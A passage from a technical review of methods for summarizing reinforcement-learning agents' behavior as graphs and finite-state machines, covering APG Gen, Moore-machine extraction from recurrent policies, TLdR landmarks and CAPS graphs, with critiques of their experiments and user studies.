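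These figures are hard to judge without a baseline. If on average only one of the 15 features mattered in a state, a program that labeled every feature unimportant would be right 93.3% of the time. Topin and Veloso don't report how many features were important. The improvement from 93% to 98.7% with more data is better evidence that the algorithm finds real patterns, since a program that didn't use the data would not improve.

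The second test measured how accurately the graph predicted the agent's actions several steps ahead, again with 15 items. The recording had half as many transitions as there were non-terminal states. In tasks that involve chance, accuracy declined gradually as the graph predicted further ahead. Topin and Veloso attribute the decline to averaging transition probabilities over the states in a node, and conclude that it is reasonable to treat the graph as a Markov chain.

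They report that the predictions were consistently correct in deterministic tasks. This cannot be true of every deterministic task at a threshold of 1. In the four-item example, the graph gives "make 3" and "make 1" equal chances after "make 4", although the state determines which one follows. Perhaps such cases were rare in the random tasks, or the program applied the threshold differently from the published algorithm.

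The third test measured how the graph grew as the task went from 5 items (32 states) to 30 items (about 1.07 billion states). Each added item doubled the number of states, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso suggest that the size of the graph depends more on how many actions the agent needs than on how many states exist.

This is the paper's strongest result, but there are two reasons for caution. One is that the recording grew with the task. It always had half as many transitions as there were non-terminal states, or about 268 million for 30 items. The running time is linear in the number of transitions, but that number grew exponentially with the number of items. The test does not show whether a recording of practical length would produce an equally good graph.

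A small graph may also have lost information. With 30 items, the agent needed about 60 actions on average to finish. A lossless graph of a deterministic run that long needs at least 60 nodes, so a graph that grows more slowly than the runs must eventually merge states that are at different distances from the end.

McCalmon and colleagues later tested APGs on five standard tasks, with agents that chose their actions partly at random. Their own CAPS graphs had similar or better fidelity in four of the tasks. The exception was a small grid world, where the agent's choices were predictable enough for the APG to memorize the action for each state. This comparison barely tests the edges, where the four-item graph had its errors.

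### When value is a poor guide to behavior

Grouping states by action first prevents the mistake described earlier of merging two states of equal value in which the shuttle robot moved in opposite directions. But two states can have the same value and action and still lead to different behavior later.

Suppose a robot carries parcels along a corridor to a junction, then turns left or right depending on the address. Both destinations are equally far away and bring the same reward. In the corridor, the address doesn't affect the action or the value, so its importance is zero and the algorithm won't split on it at any threshold. The graph then shows the robot choosing its direction at random at the junction, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the robot ignores the address.

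Value can also cause unnecessary splits. If deliveries earn double on Fridays, the day of the week may strongly affect the value but have no effect on what the robot does. The graph would then contain separate nodes for Fridays, even though the robot behaves the same as on other days.

To catch the first kind of error, one could check every node with more than one outgoing edge for a feature that predicts which edge the agent takes. The address would predict it perfectly in the corridor, as would item 3 in the four-item factory. Splitting on such features would bring APG Gen closer to partition refinement while keeping the descriptions readable.

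### Greedy splits and interacting features

APG Gen makes whichever split looks best at each step and never merges groups afterward. Suppose the agent behaves one way if alarm A or alarm B is on, and another way if neither is. The algorithm might first split on A, and then split the states without A on B. It ends up with three groups, two of which describe the same behavior. Partition refinement avoids this because it separates only states that belong apart, while APG Gen splits on differences in average value, which can also separate states that belong together.

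Looking at one feature at a time can also miss a distinction that depends on two features together. Suppose a robot has a key and a door, each of which can be red or blue. The value is −1 if the colors match and −3 if they don't, with all four combinations equally common. The average value is then −2 for red keys, blue keys, red doors and blue doors, so both features have an importance of zero and APG Gen will not split the group. Topin and Veloso reason that if no feature is important, the agent treats all the states alike, but that doesn't follow here because the value depends on whether the colors match.

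Zien and colleagues' measure can handle this case if someone adds the combination "key matches door" as a feature. But adding every pair would be slow, because 15 features have 105 pairs and APG Gen's running time grows with the square of the number of features. In *Feature Importance Measure for Non-linear Learning Algorithms*, Vidovic, Müller and colleagues (2016) extend FIRM so that it can detect features that matter only through their interaction with others. On handwritten digits, their version picked out the pixels that would turn a 3 into an 8. Its running time rose steeply with the number of samples, and they settled on 1,000, far fewer than the transitions in a typical recording.

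### From factory items to realistic agents

PrereqWorld suits APG Gen unusually well because its states are already lists of true-or-false features with obvious meanings. In other tasks someone has to define such features, although the policy and value function can keep using the original input. Numbers and categories are easy to convert. Zien and colleagues suggest using one feature for each possible value of a category, and a series of features for an ordered quantity that indicate whether it is below each possible value. A position with 100 levels becomes 99 features. For a video game, someone would first have to write code that extracts facts from the screen, as Zahavy and colleagues did for their Atari maps.

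The choice of features limits what the graph can show. If a network has learned to turn back when a lamp is on, but the lamp is not among the features, no split can isolate that habit. Topin and Veloso tested APGs on agents with exact, optimal policies, which had no such habits, so the tests could not show whether APGs expose them.

Every node has a description, but the published graphs show only a number, such as b₁₆, with an action beside it. McCalmon and colleagues object that such a graph can't be interpreted beyond its shape, and in their user test people rarely matched a scene to the right node. They also warn that the graphs can quickly become too large for bigger tasks and for policies that act partly at random. Topin and Veloso recognized the presentation problem and were already running a user study of different formats when they published the method.

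## Extracting finite-state machines from agents with memory (2019 to 2021)

The methods so far group an agent's inputs, or activations computed from them, and assume that the present input determines the action, which is false for an agent with memory. Suppose the shuttle robot's only sensor reads its cell number, so it can't see whether it is carrying a parcel. In cell 3 it gets the same reading on both trips but has to go right on one and left on the other, so it must remember which end it visited last. Clustering the sensor readings gives the five-cell graph again, in which the robot is equally likely to go left or right at every inner cell. A finer clustering would not help, because the two visits to cell 3 differ only in the robot's memory.

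Agents usually get such a memory from a recurrent neural network, which keeps a vector of numbers hₜ and updates it at every step:

aₜ = π(hₜ) and hₜ₊₁ = δ(fₜ, hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action and fₜ is the features that the network extracts from the observation. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that if two histories produce the same memory vector, the vectors will stay identical as long as the same inputs follow. The agent will then respond to the same later observations with the same actions, so merging the two moments loses no information about the agent. But two continuous vectors are almost never exactly equal, so an extraction method has to decide which ones to treat as the same.

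### Turning memory into a finite code

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted trained recurrent agents into Moore machines. They presented the method at a conference in 2019. A Moore machine has a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state, and a finite set of observation symbols. Each state is labeled with one action, and a table gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol.

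A Moore machine's edges are labeled with observations instead of the probabilities used in a policy graph. The shuttle robot needs only two memory states. It switches from "right" to "left" when the sensor reads 5, and back to "right" when the sensor reads 1. Together with the corridor, these rules reproduce the four-step trips exactly, which the two-node policy graph could not do. The rules alone can't be used to forecast anything, because the machine doesn't describe the agent's surroundings.

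The conversion has six steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record its memory vectors and observation features.
2. Train two quantized bottleneck networks (QBNs), one on the memory vectors and one on the features. A QBN compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert one QBN into the path that carries the memory from step to step, and the other into the path that carries the observation features. The agent now runs on codes.
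4. If its score has dropped, fine-tune the new network to match the original's action probabilities. Training it to match only the chosen actions was less stable.
5. Run the new network. Every distinct memory code becomes a state, every distinct observation code becomes a symbol, and every recorded transition fills one cell of the table.
6. Minimize the machine by merging states, and merge any symbols that have the same effect everywhere.

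Rounding to three values has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the network from learning. Koul and colleagues therefore used a straight-through estimator, which ignores the rounding when computing weight updates. They also replaced the usual activation function with 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around zero, making the middle value easier to produce. A code of 64 units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the Atari agents used at most a few thousand of them.

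Minimization resembles partition refinement, except that the table can have blank cells. A cell stays blank if the agent never encountered that observation in that state. Koul and colleagues took their algorithm from Paull and Unger, who designed it in 1959 for tables with blanks. The algorithm can fill the blanks in whatever way allows more merging, so two states with the same action have to stay separate only if something in the record conflicts with merging them.

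### Small machines for large networks

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with known answers. In Mode Counter, the agent must choose the action that matches a hidden mode. Observations reveal the mode in the Amnesia version, never reveal it in Blind, and reveal it only at certain moments in Tracker, where the agent has to count steps to know when to look. Minimization reduced the machines from 6 or 7 states to 4 in Amnesia, from 12 or 13 to 10 in Blind, and from between 23 and 91 to 10 in most Tracker runs. One Blind result lists 5 states before minimization and 10 after, presumably a misprint, since merging cannot add states.

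Eleven of 12 trials produced the known minimal machine. The exception was a Tracker network that scored 98%, whose minimized machine had 50 states. Something similar happened when the agents had to accept or reject strings of zeros and ones. For one set of strings, a network with an 8-unit memory code was 96% accurate and needed 115 states, while one with a 16-unit code was fully accurate and needed four. A large machine can therefore result from small errors in the codes rather than from a complicated policy.

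The ranges in the next table cover four combinations of code sizes for each Atari game.

| Game | Score of original network | Score of machine | States before minimization | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
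| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

Minimization did not change any of these scores. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from the codes, which reconstructed some rare moments badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, but the machine never pressed it and ran out of time.

Koul and colleagues concluded that the agents used memory in different ways. In Pong, each observation symbol determined the next state regardless of the previous one, so they described the agent as purely reactive, needing no memory. The Freeway agent always moved up. In Bowling, the machine had a single observation symbol, so the agent's policy was open-loop, meaning that it ignored the screen. It played an opening sequence of actions and then repeated a loop. The other three agents seemed to use both memory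 and observations.

### Why the smallest machines misled

Two of the three researchers later reconsidered this approach. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021), Danesh, Koul and colleagues report that they found the minimal machines very hard to interpret. A single state in the MsPacman machine covered moments when a ghost was close, moments without any threat, and moments near the end of the game.

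They therefore start from the machine before minimization and simplify only how it looks. They replace each run of states without branches with one arrow labeled with its length, unroll loops that the agent always leaves at the same point into such runs, and merge parallel arrows between two states. This leaves the decision points, the states from which the next state depends on the observation.

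Differential attention is a method for finding what in the observation determines the branch taken at each decision point. It compares two screens that lead to different branches and assigns each pixel a share of the difference between their codes, with the shares adding up to the whole difference. Functional pruning then tests whether each branch matters. It removes branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the agent down the most common branch instead. If the score does not fall by more than a set tolerance, the branch stays out.

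The table shows their results with the larger of two code sizes.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | States in minimal machine | Decision points in minimal machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| MsPacman | 895 | 34 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| CartPole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| LunarLander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 | 19 |

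In Boxing, the original machine never branches, but every state of the minimal machine does. The shuttle robot shows how merging can create branches. Suppose its network has a different memory code at each of the eight steps of its routine. The unminimized machine is a ring of eight states without a decision point, because each state occurred with only one sensor reading. Minimization adds the missing transitions and merges the ring into two states, "right" and "left", each with a decision point. A reader would conclude that the robot turns around because it sees cell 5, but the network might be counting four moves and ignoring the sensor.

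Both machines reproduce the recorded runs perfectly, so more recordings of the same routine could not distinguish them. If an experimenter held the robot in place for one step on the way out, a robot that counts would turn back in cell 4 without a parcel, while one that relies on its sensor would continue to cell 5.

The same problem affects the claim that the Pong agent needed no memory. Its machines had almost as many observation symbols as states, which suggests that nearly every step had its own symbol. If each symbol always comes before the same action, the blanks allow minimization to merge all states that share an action, leaving one state for each of Pong's three actions. The minimized machine looks reactive whether or not the network uses its memory. A smaller machine with the same recorded behavior can therefore hide distinctions the network makes and suggest ones it doesn't.

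Danesh and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Pong. After simplifying one machine, they found a single decision point, which the agent reached once per round and where it chose among three loops. The screens that led to different loops were almost identical. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent had learned a separate routine for each case. After pruning left only one routine, the agent still scored the maximum of 21.

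All seven Atari agents could be pruned to open-loop policies without losing points, and so could agents the researchers trained with another algorithm, R2D2. In these games, the pixels marked by saliency maps often did not matter to an agent's strategy, though the maps in earlier studies had made it easy to assume that they did.

But functional pruning shows only what an agent could do without and still score as well. The Pong agent did react to the ball's starting position, so a faithful description of its behavior has to include this. An unbranched graph also doesn't show that an agent ignores the screen. The games were deterministic, so if an agent's memory never returned to an earlier code, its graph would be a straight line no matter how much its actions depended on the screen.

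*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) had already warned that deterministic Atari games don't distinguish agents that respond to the game from agents that have memorized a sequence of actions. It proposed "sticky actions", which make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. When Danesh and colleagues tried games with randomness, the code sequences from different runs had little in common, and they could not extract a readable machine. They could not tell whether their method was at fault or the agents had stored many separate routines.

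The control tasks, which do involve chance, gave more convincing results. The CartPole agent pushed the cart left until the pole's velocity passed a threshold, then pushed right, which is a sensible way to balance a pole. In LunarLander, pruning removed few decision points, so the agent did depend on its observations. Minimization also lowered the LunarLander score from 204.9 to 147, probably because new runs reached combinations of state and observation that were blank in the table, where the merged machine's behavior was a guess.

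Milani and colleagues' objection to the whole approach is that the agent acts as if it followed the extracted machine but does not work that way internally. This matters a great deal for predicting what the original network will do in a new situation, but little if the machine is used in the agent's place.

### Extraction in 2026

Using the extracted machine in place of the network is now the better-developed application. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues train recurrent agents on tasks with hidden information, extract a small controller from each, and compute the controller's exact performance with software that checks every possible run. They identify three weaknesses in QBNs: the number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units, memory updates cannot be random, and the straight-through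 estimator biases training. Their own bottleneck outputs probabilities over a fixed number of memory states.

In a drone task with 520,000 states, a controller with three memory states succeeded with probability 0.58, compared with about 0.61 for the network. The user sets the maximum number of memory states, so this number doesn't measure how much the agent remembers. The controllers may also be hard to read, because they choose actions from the memory state and the observation together. One task has 158,000 observations, so three memory states give about 474,000 combinations. In a harder task, the controller fell further behind as the network improved. A version with continuous memory kept up, so the loss came from limiting the memory.

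Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, go further by proving that their extracted machines add and multiply correctly for numbers of any length. They trained recurrent networks to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on a grid, then extracted the machines by grouping nearby memory vectors, using smaller distances whenever the groups led to contradictions. The proof applies to the networks themselves only under further assumptions, which they support with experiments.

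They also show that a machine can match every recorded run and still be wrong. They built a 14-state machine for binary addition that agrees with every correct run on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Their trained networks avoided this error, but the training runs alone did not rule it out.

For transformers, which process a whole sequence without a single recurrent memory vector, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) adapts an older algorithm that chooses input sequences and records the network's output on each. This method could cover cases missing from recordings, although some of the chosen sequences may never occur in an agent's environment. Other researchers look for the states inside the network. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026),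 a simple classifier recovered the state of a known machine from a network's memory with 94% to 99.6% accuracy. As with the Atari clusters, this result doesn't show that the agent uses the information.

Researchers now also build finite-state machines from the recorded steps of agents based on large language models, without looking inside the network. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) merges all moments that follow the same kind of step, such as a search or an edit, into one state. The resulting machines have 7 to 43 states and can follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. The share of steps a machine could follow was no better than chance at predicting which runs would fail, but measures based on how the agent behaved in each state did much better.

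Merging by the last step also discards useful history. For one coding agent, considering up to five earlier steps reduced the uncertainty about the next step from 1.07 to 0.74 bits. Cho and colleagues also report that one machine built from the runs of four language models replays each model's runs perfectly, and they take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape behavior more than the model does. Perfect replay is weak evidence, because the machine contains nearly every pair of consecutive steps from the four models' runs. The large overlap between machines built separately for each model supports the claim better.

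*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) instead separates two moments when what follows them differs, even if they look the same. This is the right criterion for an agent with memory, but the algorithm merges moments unless it finds a difference in the data, and with only 20 runs per task it could easily miss rare differences.

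## Adding levels of detail and language labels (2020 to 2023)

A machine with a thousand states is easier to understand if the reader can start with a rough outline and look closer where necessary. Milani and colleagues suggest hierarchical graphs, in which an upper graph shows the subtasks and lower graphs show how the agent carries out each one. The reader also needs a description in words of what each node contains, but an APG uses numbers and a SAMDP uses average screen images.

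Two methods from the early 2020s let the reader choose the level of detail. TLdR lists facts that the agent always brings about on its way to a goal. CAPS clusters recorded states into a tree, draws a graph at a chosen height of the tree and labels each node with a sentence. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extended CAPS to answer "what if" questions.

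### Landmarks on the way to the goal

In *TLdR* (2020), Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati borrow the idea of a landmark from automated planning, where it means a fact that becomes true on every route from the start to the goal. A policy landmark only has to become true in every successful run of one particular policy. If a travel assistant's policy always uses a taxi, "in a taxi" is a policy landmark, even though there are other ways to the airport.

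The summary is a set of facts, called landmarks, and the order in which they occur. In the paper's example, a traveler reaches a train station, then the shuttle station, the airport and gate 10, and then boards the plane. A reader who wants more detail can pick two neighboring landmarks, and the same method finds the landmarks between them.

The method needs a model of the task and a table of the states the policy can reach. It turns each state into an action in a simpler planning problem. The action requires the facts of that state and adds all the facts that could hold next, but never makes a fact false. Planning software then finds the facts that no plan can avoid. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that every fact found this way is a policy landmark, although this compact version may miss some. In a driving task with flat tires, the policies reached 3,973 states on average, which the method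 summarized with about six landmarks. Without a fixed policy, the task had no landmarks.

In a user study, 41 people read about a policy and chose four of 13 facts to include in a summary. Landmarks made up 76% of their choices, compared with the 38% to 46% expected from random choices. People therefore seem to find landmarks natural as subgoals, but the study did not test whether a list of landmarks helps anyone predict the agent's behavior.

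A landmark must occur in every successful run, which also limits what the list can contain. If the traveler takes a train on weekdays and a bus on weekends, neither is on the list. A taxi used in 999 of 1,000 successful runs is not a landmark either, and failed runs don't count. The definition allows alternatives such as "on a train or on a bus", but Sreedharan and colleagues used only single facts. But if the task and the policy are both deterministic, every run from the same start is identical, so every state on the route is a landmark. For the shuttle robot, the list would include every cell of the corridor.

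### A tree of clusters

CAPS doesn't need a model of the task, and its graph can show branches. McCalmon and colleagues build it in five steps:

1. Ask the user for predicates about the task, and record fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behavior. Each record contains the state, the action, the state's estimated value, the entropy of the policy in that state (how evenly it spreads its choice over the actions) and the next state.
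2. Cluster the records into a tree.
3. Choose the height at which to cut the tree.
4. Count the moves between clusters to get the edges. Each edge carries an action and a probability.
5. Write a label for every node from the user's predicates, and mark the nodes that seem critical.

The clustering algorithm is CLTree, which Liu, Xia and Yu (2000) introduced in *Clustering Through Decision Tree Construction*. CLTree uses a decision tree to cluster unlabeled data. A decision tree normally needs examples from two classes, so CLTree treats the real points as one class and adds artificial points, spread evenly over the whole space, as the other. The tree then learns to separate the two. If an agent's recorded positions all lie between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, the gap in the middle contains only artificial points. The tree cuts at 3 and 7, and the two regions with real points become clusters.

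Each extra level of the tree splits some of the clusters above it, so a reader can see which smaller clusters make up a larger one. K-means does not guarantee this, because changing the number of clusters can move all the boundaries.

However, gaps in the data may not match changes in behavior. A car that moves smoothly along a slope leaves no gap in the data where its driver switches from one pedal to the other. McCalmon and colleagues therefore include the action and the estimated value among the features for clustering. This helps separate states where the agent acts differently, but CLTree doesn't check where the states lead. Like APG Gen, it can merge states that have the same action and similar values but lead to different places.

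### Choosing the height

A user can choose the height by hand or let CAPS choose the one that minimizes

(1/|C|) · Σ_c (V(c) − V̂(c))² + (1/|C|) · Σ_c H(c) + α|C|

Here |C| is the number of clusters. V(c) is the average value of the states in cluster c, and V̂(c) is the value implied by the graph. H(c) is the entropy of the actions recorded in c, which is zero if the agent always took the same action there. The last term penalizes large graphs, and α sets the size of the penalty.

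The published formula for the implied value is

V̂(c) = γ · Σ_{c′} P(c′ | c) · V(c′)

This formula omits the reward the agent receives in c. By the Bellman equation, it should begin with the average immediate reward. Without that term, even a lossless graph has a value error wherever the agent receives a reward.

The three groupings of the shuttle robot show the effect. The calculation assumes a reward of 1 per delivery and γ = 0.9.

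| Grouping | Nodes | Value error as published | Value error with the reward | Average action entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| by flag | 2 | 0.036 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| by cell | 5 | 0.065 | 0.039 | 0.6 |
| by both | 8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

The published formula gives the lossless graph the largest error of the three. McCalmon and colleagues report that the value error fell as their own graphs grew, so the omission may be a misprint.

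Adding the reward corrects the order, but the two-node graph still scores almost as well as the lossless one, even though it gives the wrong length for most trips. A penalty of 0.0001 per node would be enough for CAPS to select the two-node graph. A small value error is therefore weak evidence that the edges are right. The result also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying them all by 10 makes the value error 100 times as large without changing the entropy or the size penalty, so α has to suit the task.

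### Turning a cluster into a sentence

Unlike Hayes and Shah's method, CAPS tolerates exceptions when it describes a cluster. It keeps every predicate that is true in more than a set share β of the cluster's states, then joins the remaining predicates in pairs:

- If the user has marked two predicates as mutually exclusive, such as "moving left" and "moving right", CAPS joins them with "or".
- Otherwise it computes how strongly the two are correlated across the states of the cluster. It uses "and" if the correlation is above a threshold and "or" if it is not.

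CAPS also avoids Boolean minimization, whose running time and memory, as Liu and colleagues point out, grow exponentially with the number of predicates.

Hayes and Shah's method could not describe one Cartpole cluster, which CAPS labeled as states where the pole is standing up, the cart is moving left or right, and the cart is on the left or in the middle.

Correlation is a poor test for "and" because it measures whether two facts vary together, not whether both are usually true. If each fact is true in 90% of a cluster's states and they are never false at the same time, both are true in 80% of the states, but their correlation is about −0.11, so the rule chooses "or". When both facts are true in every state, which is the clearest case for "and", the correlation is undefined because neither fact varies. The program presumably handles this case separately. A simpler rule would use "and" whenever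 both facts are true together in a large enough share of the states.

The labels come after the clustering, so badly chosen predicates can't lower the graph's fidelity. But this order also means a cluster may have no simple description in the user's words. An APG's nodes, by contrast, follow from readable features, but the graph can't separate states that those features don't distinguish.

### What "or" can hide

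A label with "or" may be true of every state in a node and still cover situations that have little in common. The Cartpole label above allows four combinations of position and direction. The node might contain all four, or only a cart on the left moving right and a cart in the middle moving left. In the second case the cart always moves in a sensible direction, but a reader can't tell this from the label.

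The shuttle robot's five-cell graph is a worse case. With "empty" and "carrying" as mutually exclusive predicates, the node for cell 3 would get the label "in cell 3 and either empty or carrying". This label sounds complete and mentions the fact that determines the robot's direction, but it doesn't connect that fact to the edges, so the robot still appears to go left or right at random.

The word "or" in a label at least shows that the node is mixed, but the label omits any predicate that is true in too few of the node's states to meet the threshold β. If β is 0.2 and the robot carries a parcel in 10% of a node's states, the label is "empty". Raising β makes the labels shorter but omits more. At 0.5 or higher, two mutually exclusive predicates could never appear together, because they cannot each be true in more than half of the states. The published labels do join such predicates, so β must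 have been below 0.5.

Better labels could list the combinations that occur, with their shares, such as "on the left and moving right (60%), in the middle and moving left (40%)". A combination that predicts which edge the agent takes would also be a good reason to split the node.

### The Mountain Car graph

The most detailed example of a CAPS graph comes from Mountain Car, a task in which a car starts in a valley and must reach the top of the hill on the right. The car's engine is too weak for it to drive straight up, so it must build speed by rolling back and forth. At each step it can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. A state is just two numbers, the car's position and velocity.

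McCalmon and colleagues supplied five predicates for position, from "high up on the left slope" to "high up on the right slope", and five for velocity, such as "moving right slowly". In the resulting graph, the car begins at the bottom and alternates among all three actions. Once it is high up on the left slope, it usually stops accelerating. It then rolls down through the valley and climbs the right slope fast enough to reach the goal. The graph is informative because someone who knew only the rules would probably expect the car to accelerate right all the time.

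The branches at the bottom are ambiguous, like the forks in a SAMDP. The agent may choose at random there, since its policy is stochastic, or the node may mix positions and speeds that call for different actions.

CAPS outlines the node high on the left slope in red because it counts as critical. For a stochastic policy, CAPS averages the policy's entropy over each node's states and marks the 10% of nodes with the lowest averages. For a deterministic policy, it uses the largest difference between the estimated values of two actions instead of entropy.

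Low entropy means that the agent nearly always makes the same choice, but that choice may not matter. An agent can be just as certain when any action would do, or when it is wrong. The 10% rule also marks nodes as critical whether or not the task contains any real danger. In both critical nodes of the Blackjack graph, for example, the agent has a good hand, the dealer does not, and the agent takes no more cards, a decision most players would find easy.

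Another node in the Blackjack graph shows that the agent always takes another card when its hand is worth 16 or less. Standard advice is to stop at 16 if the dealer shows a weak card such as a 6. Unless the recording happened to contain no such hands, the agent is making a mistake, although McCalmon and colleagues do not comment on it.

The Cartpole graph has no node for a fallen pole. McCalmon and colleagues take this to mean that the agent did not fail during the recorded steps. The recording covers fewer than 500 steps, so it can't rule out failures outside them.

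### Fidelity against the earlier graphs

McCalmon and colleagues compared the fidelity of CAPS, SAMDPs, and APGs, averaging over ten graphs per method for each task. CAPS matched or beat both other methods on every task except the small grid world that favored the APG. Its fidelity was also similar for agents trained with PPO, which produced stochastic policies, and DQN, which produced deterministic ones. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the SAMDP graphs to their dependence on hand-made features.

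A stochastic agent's randomness limits how well a summary of it can score. If the agent takes its most likely action 60% of the time in some state, even the best summary, which always predicts that action, will be wrong the other 40% of the time. A low score can therefore result from the agent's randomness or from a poor graph.

McCalmon and colleagues also do not explain how they assigned new states to nodes in the test. The action is one of the features used for clustering, but in a fair test it is what the graph has to predict. If the program used the recorded action to find the node, the prediction was partly based on the answer.

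### A test with online workers

They also tested whether people could use the graphs. Only 12 of the 49 papers that Milani and colleagues reviewed included a user study.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a still image from Mountain Car with a CAPS graph, an APG, a SAMDP graph or no graph. Each worker saw only one kind of graph. They picked the node that matched the image, learned the correct node, and then predicted the agent's next action. Correct answers earned a bonus. McCalmon and colleagues report 120 workers and 163 responses, while Liu and colleagues report 163 workers.

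The paper's headline result is that people identified both the node and the action correctly 80% of the time with CAPS, against 10% with the next best method. These figures cover only the 20 responses per method on which people spent the most time. The table gives results for all responses and, in the last column, for the slowest 20.

| Graph | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct | Both correct, slowest 20 |
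|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | – |
| APG | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 5% |
| SAMDP | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 10% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 80% |

CAPS scored clearly higher than the SAMDP graph both with all responses included and with only slow ones. The fairer comparison is the one with all responses, 70% against 16%. Restricting the results to slow responses raised the score for CAPS and lowered it for the SAMDP graph, so the ratio between them grew from about four and a half to eight.

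Without a graph, only one of 33 responses named the right action. Random guessing among three actions would have been right about 11 times, so people were following a wrong intuition rather than guessing. McCalmon and colleagues chose Mountain Car because its solution is counterintuitive, which makes it a good test of whether a graph can correct a mistaken belief. The benefit would probably be smaller where people already expect the right behavior.

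The counts behind the table also suggest that the way the APG was drawn was a problem. Of the 38 people who picked the wrong node and then learned the right one, about ten predicted the correct action. That is no better than chance, even though an APG shows the action beside each node. With CAPS, about eight of the ten people in the same position predicted correctly. Many people apparently could not read the APG at all, so their answers are little evidence of whether its nodes grouped the right states.

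The study can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the clusters, because only the CAPS graph described its nodes in words. Matching a picture of a car on the left slope to a node labeled "on the left slope" is mostly a reading task. A better experiment would put the same kind of labels on all three graphs and also show the CAPS graph without labels. The study does support the more modest conclusion that a labeled graph is much easier to use than an unlabeled one.

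In a comparison that is relevant to the clusters, McCalmon and colleagues also tested labeled CAPS graphs of other sizes. They judged that the size chosen by their objective best balanced comprehension with low action entropy.

The test was also limited to one task and three hand-picked images. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, a still image doesn't show velocity, which is half of the state. Both questions concern a single moment, so a person could answer them perfectly without understanding why the car rolls backward first, which is the kind of plan that a policy graph should explain.

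### Asking "what if"

A policy graph built from recordings shows what the agent does, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. Liu and colleagues add this information by placing the agent in a critical state, forcing it to take another action, and letting it follow its policy from there. They then compare how many steps the agent needs to finish and how likely it is to fail with the same measures for its original behavior.

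CAPS estimates the probability of failure with a small neural network trained on about 100,000 samples of the agent's behavior, over 200 times as many as the graph requires. The network predicts how likely the agent is to fail within a set number of steps, and CAPS displays the average prediction for the states in each node. In the Mountain Car graph, the node for a car high on the left slope and moving slowly left shows 47 remaining steps and a failure probability of 0%.

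Averaging brings back the problem of mixed nodes. If failure is certain from one of a node's 50 states and impossible from the other 49, the node shows a failure probability of 2%, which looks like a small risk in every state. The failure probability is also less useful in games of chance such as Blackjack, where the agent can lose from any node. Liu and colleagues concede that it did not give a clear explanation there.

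About 50 students, most of whom knew little or nothing about reinforcement learning, took part in a second user study. They rated their confidence, studied a CAPS graph and answered three questions about it. They could then ask up to three "what if" questions before rating their confidence again. Each student did this for Mountain Car, a simple grid world, or both.

According to the abstract, 68.2% of users became more confident in their understanding after the counterfactual explanations. The detailed results do not contain this figure:

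| Task | People | Confidence rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 44 | 21 (48%) | 15 (34%) | 8 (18%) |
| Grid world | 51 | 15 (29%) | 26 (51%) | 10 (20%) |

The 68.2% figure corresponds to 30 of 44 people. It may include some who started at the highest rating and stayed there, but Liu and colleagues do not say so. Many people started at that rating, so their confidence could not rise. Among the rest, confidence rose for 21 of 28 in Mountain Car and 15 of 20 in the grid world.

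Even a correct count would measure confidence, not understanding, and the study's data show that the two can differ widely. In the grid world, only 55% of the 31 people who began with the highest confidence correctly answered how many steps the agent would take, while all nine who began at the second-lowest level answered correctly. Milani and colleagues warn that evaluations should test whether explanations are useful, not only whether people believe they are.

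The "what if" questions may not have caused the rise in confidence. Participants gave their first rating alongside the task description, before they reached the page with the graph, so the graph alone could have produced the change. The wording also changed, from understanding the environment in the first question to understanding the agent in the last. A control group that saw the graph without the counterfactual tool would have helped isolate the tool's effect.

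Students also answered the three comprehension questions before they could use the tool, so their accuracy can't measure what the tool added. In Mountain Car, 98% of students correctly named the agent's action in a given state, 98% gave the right failure probability and 80% gave the right number of steps. All three answers were on the graph, so the results show that students could read it but do not show that they could predict what the agent would do in a situation the graph did not cover.

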